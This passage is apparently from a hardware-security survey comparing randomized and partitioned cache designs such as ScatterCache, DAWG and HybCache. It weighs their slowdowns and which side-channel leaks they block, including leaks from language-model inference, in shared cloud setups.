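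SassCache is the exception. It lets a program running alone use only part of the cache, so misses rose by 53% on SPEC and 42% on GAP. At the same clock speed as the others, its instructions per cycle fell by 5.3% on SPEC and 11.3% on GAP.

Extra misses would probably matter more in a commercial processor. In these tests, the memory's clock ran four times as fast as the core's. A commercial core runs at several gigahertz, so it would wait many more cycles for each miss. However, a chip maker might hide some of ScatterCache's delay by computing the indexes while the processor is still searching its private caches, as Werner and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues put the calculation inside the LLC, where it starts only after that search has failed.

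ScatterCache's good results also exclude any slowdown from changing its key, which it might need to do. Of the four designs, only CEASER-S has machinery for moving lines to new positions under a new key, and that machinery slowed its clock. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) found that dividing a cache into more groups, as ScatterCache does, does not remove the threat unless the key also changes. A ScatterCache that changed its key gradually might therefore lose some clock speed too. Flushing the whole cache at each key change would avoid the need for this machinery, but programs would then have to reload their data.

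### Why DAWG's figures are not comparable

Wang and colleagues left out partitioned caches because they judged that such caches give up flexibility and performance. They did not measure this, so the study does not show whether DAWG would be faster or slower than ScatterCache.

The simulated figures for DAWG instead usually come from comparing a program that has part of the cache with the same program using all of it. The program is much slower only if its data no longer fits in the part it has. ScatterCache lets every program use the whole cache, and the slowdown it causes depends mainly on how often the program accesses the last-level cache.

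The simulations also leave out possible delays in DAWG's circuits. Kiriansky and colleagues did not build the extra logic gate that DAWG adds to each access, and Ramkrishnan and colleagues gave DAWG and the ordinary cache the same access time in their simulator. One gate is far simpler than anything MIRAGE adds, so the delay may be negligible. But the gate is part of the circuit that checks for hits, the same kind of circuit that slowed MIRAGE. Tests of separate parts also failed to predict the clock speed of three of the four randomized designs.

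Ramkrishnan and colleagues list eight ways for each of eight domains, which makes 64 ways, while the ordinary cache in their comparison has 16. Their average loss of about 20% therefore does not describe a 16-way DAWG cache divided into eight equal parts. They also say that partitioning only slightly slows two programs that read large amounts of data from memory, but their table shows one losing about 2% of its speed and the other 49%.

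ScatterCache's results are another reason to be cautious about DAWG's reported slowdowns. In Werner and colleagues' simulations, adding up to five cycles to each access slowed the GAP programs by less than 2%. In hardware, adding three cycles reduced the programs' instructions per cycle by 6.3%. The processors and data were different, so the simulation was not necessarily wrong, but a similar difference for DAWG would be larger than many of its reported slowdowns.

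### Which leaks each design stops

The table's entries apply when ScatterCache protects only the LLC, as its designers mainly intended, and DAWG partitions every cache. "Tested" means researchers simulated an attack on the design or on an equivalent one. "Deduced" means the answer follows from how the design works.

| Leak | ScatterCache in the LLC | DAWG in every cache |
|---|---|---|
| Shared library code, from another core | blocked except for a small gap (deduced) | blocked (tested) |
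| Contention in the LLC | slowed, not stopped (tested) | blocked (tested) |
| Contention in a core's private cache | no protection (deduced) | blocked (deduced) |
| Occupancy of the LLC | still leaks (tested) | blocked while shares stay fixed (tested) |
| KV-cache reuse | no protection (deduced) | no protection (deduced) |

Both designs protect shared library code by giving each domain its own cached copy, but ScatterCache's protection is weaker if the attacker and victim share a core. If the attacker flushes a line of library code and the victim loads it again, the line enters the core's L1 cache, and the attacker can then reload it from there without reaching the LLC. Restricting the flush instruction, as Werner and colleagues recommend, would make this harder but would not separate the two programs in the L1 cache.

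The evidence is strongest for contention in the LLC. Purnal and colleagues simulated a successful attack on an AES program running on a cache like ScatterCache, while Ramkrishnan and colleagues' simulated attacker saw no difference on DAWG. If an attacker can repeat its observations, ScatterCache therefore only makes the attack longer.

The attack on a language model's decode table happens in a core's L1 cache, so changing the LLC does not affect it. Using ScatterCache in the L1 cache as well would be slow. The fastest version of QARMA, the cipher that Werner and colleagues suggest, takes at least 2.2 nanoseconds, or about nine cycles at 4 GHz. For the LLC, the processor can hide that delay by running the cipher while it searches the private caches, which takes about 3 nanoseconds, but in the L1 cache the delay would slow nearly every memory access.

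DAWG can divide the L1 cache between two programs running on the same core. That should stop both parts of the decode-table attack, because the attacker could not reload the victim's cached copy of the library code, and the victim's lookups could not evict the attacker's cache lines. No one has tested this. When Kiriansky and colleagues simulated partitions of the private caches, they measured only speed.

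The tests of partitioning against occupancy attacks used fixed shares of ways, as DAWG does when the operating system does not resize them. Chakraborty and colleagues consider it an open problem to design a randomized cache that resists both contention and occupancy attacks and is as efficient as an ordinary cache.

Neither design affects KV-cache reuse between users of one language-model service. DAWG could help only if the service ran a separate process for each user, each in its own domain, and those processes stopped sharing stored results. But ending that sharing would stop the leak even without DAWG.

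For memory that two domains both write to, which DAWG forbids, ScatterCache makes the sharing possible but not private.

### Four long-lived tenants

Suppose a cloud company rents one processor to four customers for several months. Each customer has its own cores and virtual machine, and one customer runs an inference service.

DAWG fits this case well. With a 16-way LLC, each of the four customers can have four ways. If the host's own software needs a separate way, 15 remain, so three customers get four ways and one gets three. Customers with their own cores can keep all of their private caches. The company can set the shares once, at the start, which avoids the leaks caused by resizing.

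The slowdown would depend on the customers' programs. Going by Kiriansky and colleagues' simulations, most programs like those in PARSEC should slow down by less than 7% with a quarter of the LLC and full private caches. A customer whose data only just exceeds its share of the cache could see a much larger slowdown and might need extra ways or another machine.

DAWG can also separate customers who take turns on the same cores. For example, it can give each of four domains two ways of an eight-way L2 cache, so the system does not have to flush that cache every time it switches between domains.

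ScatterCache suits long rentals poorly because they give an attacker so much time. Purnal and colleagues estimate that their AES attack would take only minutes, so a neighbour that stays for months could repeat it thousands of times. Changing the key would not fully protect a fixed secret, such as a network's architecture, because the attacker can combine observations across keys. ScatterCache would make more sense if customers could tolerate some leakage and needed more cache at different times, since each could use space that the others left free.

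### Hundreds of short jobs

Now suppose the processor has 128 cores and runs hundreds of small jobs for different customers, each lasting a few seconds on a single core. A 16-way DAWG cache can separate only 16 jobs at a time, so the company would have to leave most cores idle or put customers who distrust each other into the same domain.

Kiriansky and colleagues suggest two workarounds. Chip makers could add ways, for example by going from 20 to 32, but that is still far short of 128. On processors whose private caches can hold data that is not in the LLC, the system could instead give single-core jobs no LLC ways at all. Those jobs would have to fetch from memory everything that did not fit in their private caches. The directory that tracks the private caches, which also has a limited number of ways, would need partitioning too.

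ScatterCache can give every job its own identifier without dividing the cache. When a core switches jobs, the operating system changes the identifier and does not have to flush the whole cache. The operating system must still write modified data back to memory before giving a job's pages to another domain.

Changing keys or identifiers often also helps because, as Werner and colleagues point out, an attacker has to build new eviction sets after each change. If each job gets a fresh identifier, what an attacker has learned about which lines collide with the victim's becomes useless when the job ends. A search that takes minutes would not finish during a job that lasts seconds.

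This protects a secret used in one job better than a secret used in many. If a customer runs the same neural network in every job, an attacker might combine weak observations from hundreds of jobs, as attackers can across key changes. No one has measured how well this works when only the identifier changes. The attacker can still count evictions to estimate how much data its neighbours load, but with hundreds of jobs running, it would be hard to tell whose data it was.

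ScatterCache leaves its space undivided, but separate identifiers take up some of it by duplicating shared data. If 100 jobs each use the same 200 KB of library code, an ordinary LLC needs one copy, while ScatterCache could fill 20 MB with copies. The operating system could give the library a common identifier, but then attackers could again detect who was using it.

ScatterCache is therefore the more practical of the two for this workload, as long as the company accepts that it limits leaks without eliminating them. If the jobs need strict isolation, set partitioning is a better choice than DAWG because it supports hundreds of domains.

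### What hybrids offer

Both cases assume that every customer needs protection. *HybCache* instead assumes that only a small part of the work on a machine is sensitive. Ordinary programs use the whole cache as usual. Isolated programs can use only a few ways in each set, and the hardware treats those ways as one small cache in which a line can go anywhere.

With two ways per set, the 2 MB cache would have 4,096 slots for isolated programs. When such a program loads a line, the cache puts it in one of these slots at random, so an eviction reveals nothing about the line's address. Each line carries a 4-bit identifier, and a program can hit only on its own domain's lines. One of the 16 identifiers marks ordinary programs, which leaves 15 for isolated domains.

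The designers simulated mixes of two SPEC CPU2006 programs with one of them isolated. Among isolated programs that slowed down, the average slowdown was 5.0% with two ways per set and 3.5% with three. The worst was 16%, for an engineering program whose data no longer fitted in its cache space. The other program in each mix ran at least as fast as before. Isolating two programs out of four increased the slowdowns by up to two percentage points, because the two shared the same small space.

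HybCache leaves the occupancy channel open because domains can still evict one another's lines. It also does not suit the four-tenant case, because all four would want isolation and would crowd into a small part of the cache. It suits a machine with one or two sensitive services among many ordinary programs.

The hardware also limits where HybCache is practical. A line can be anywhere in the isolated space, so the cache has to search all of it at once. The designers estimate that this takes about 458,000 logic gates for 2,048 slots, but the LLC in their simulations had 8,192 slots with two ways per set. They acknowledge that the search has more overhead in a large cache and suggest strict partitioning for the LLC.

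The isolated space is much smaller in an L1 cache. With one way in each of 128 sets, an isolated attacker would need about 695 accesses on average to push everything out of the 128 slots, and would then learn only how many lines the victim had loaded. This isolation could protect the decode-table lookup in a local language model. Isolating the whole model would also restrict its matrix arithmetic to the small space, so it would be better to isolate only the code that converts tokens to text. HybCache's designers say it could in principle isolate part of a program, but developers would have to mark that part.

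For hundreds of short jobs, the opposite combination looks more promising, with DAWG in the private caches and ScatterCache in the LLC. Only one or two programs run on a core at once, so DAWG's limit on domains would rarely matter there. The system would have to clear a domain's ways before giving them to the next job, but private caches are small, so there is little to clear. ScatterCache would handle the many domains in the LLC, where the delay from its index calculation is easier to hide. This combination should stop the attack on the decode table, but it would still leak through contention and occupancy in the LLC, and its speed is unknown.
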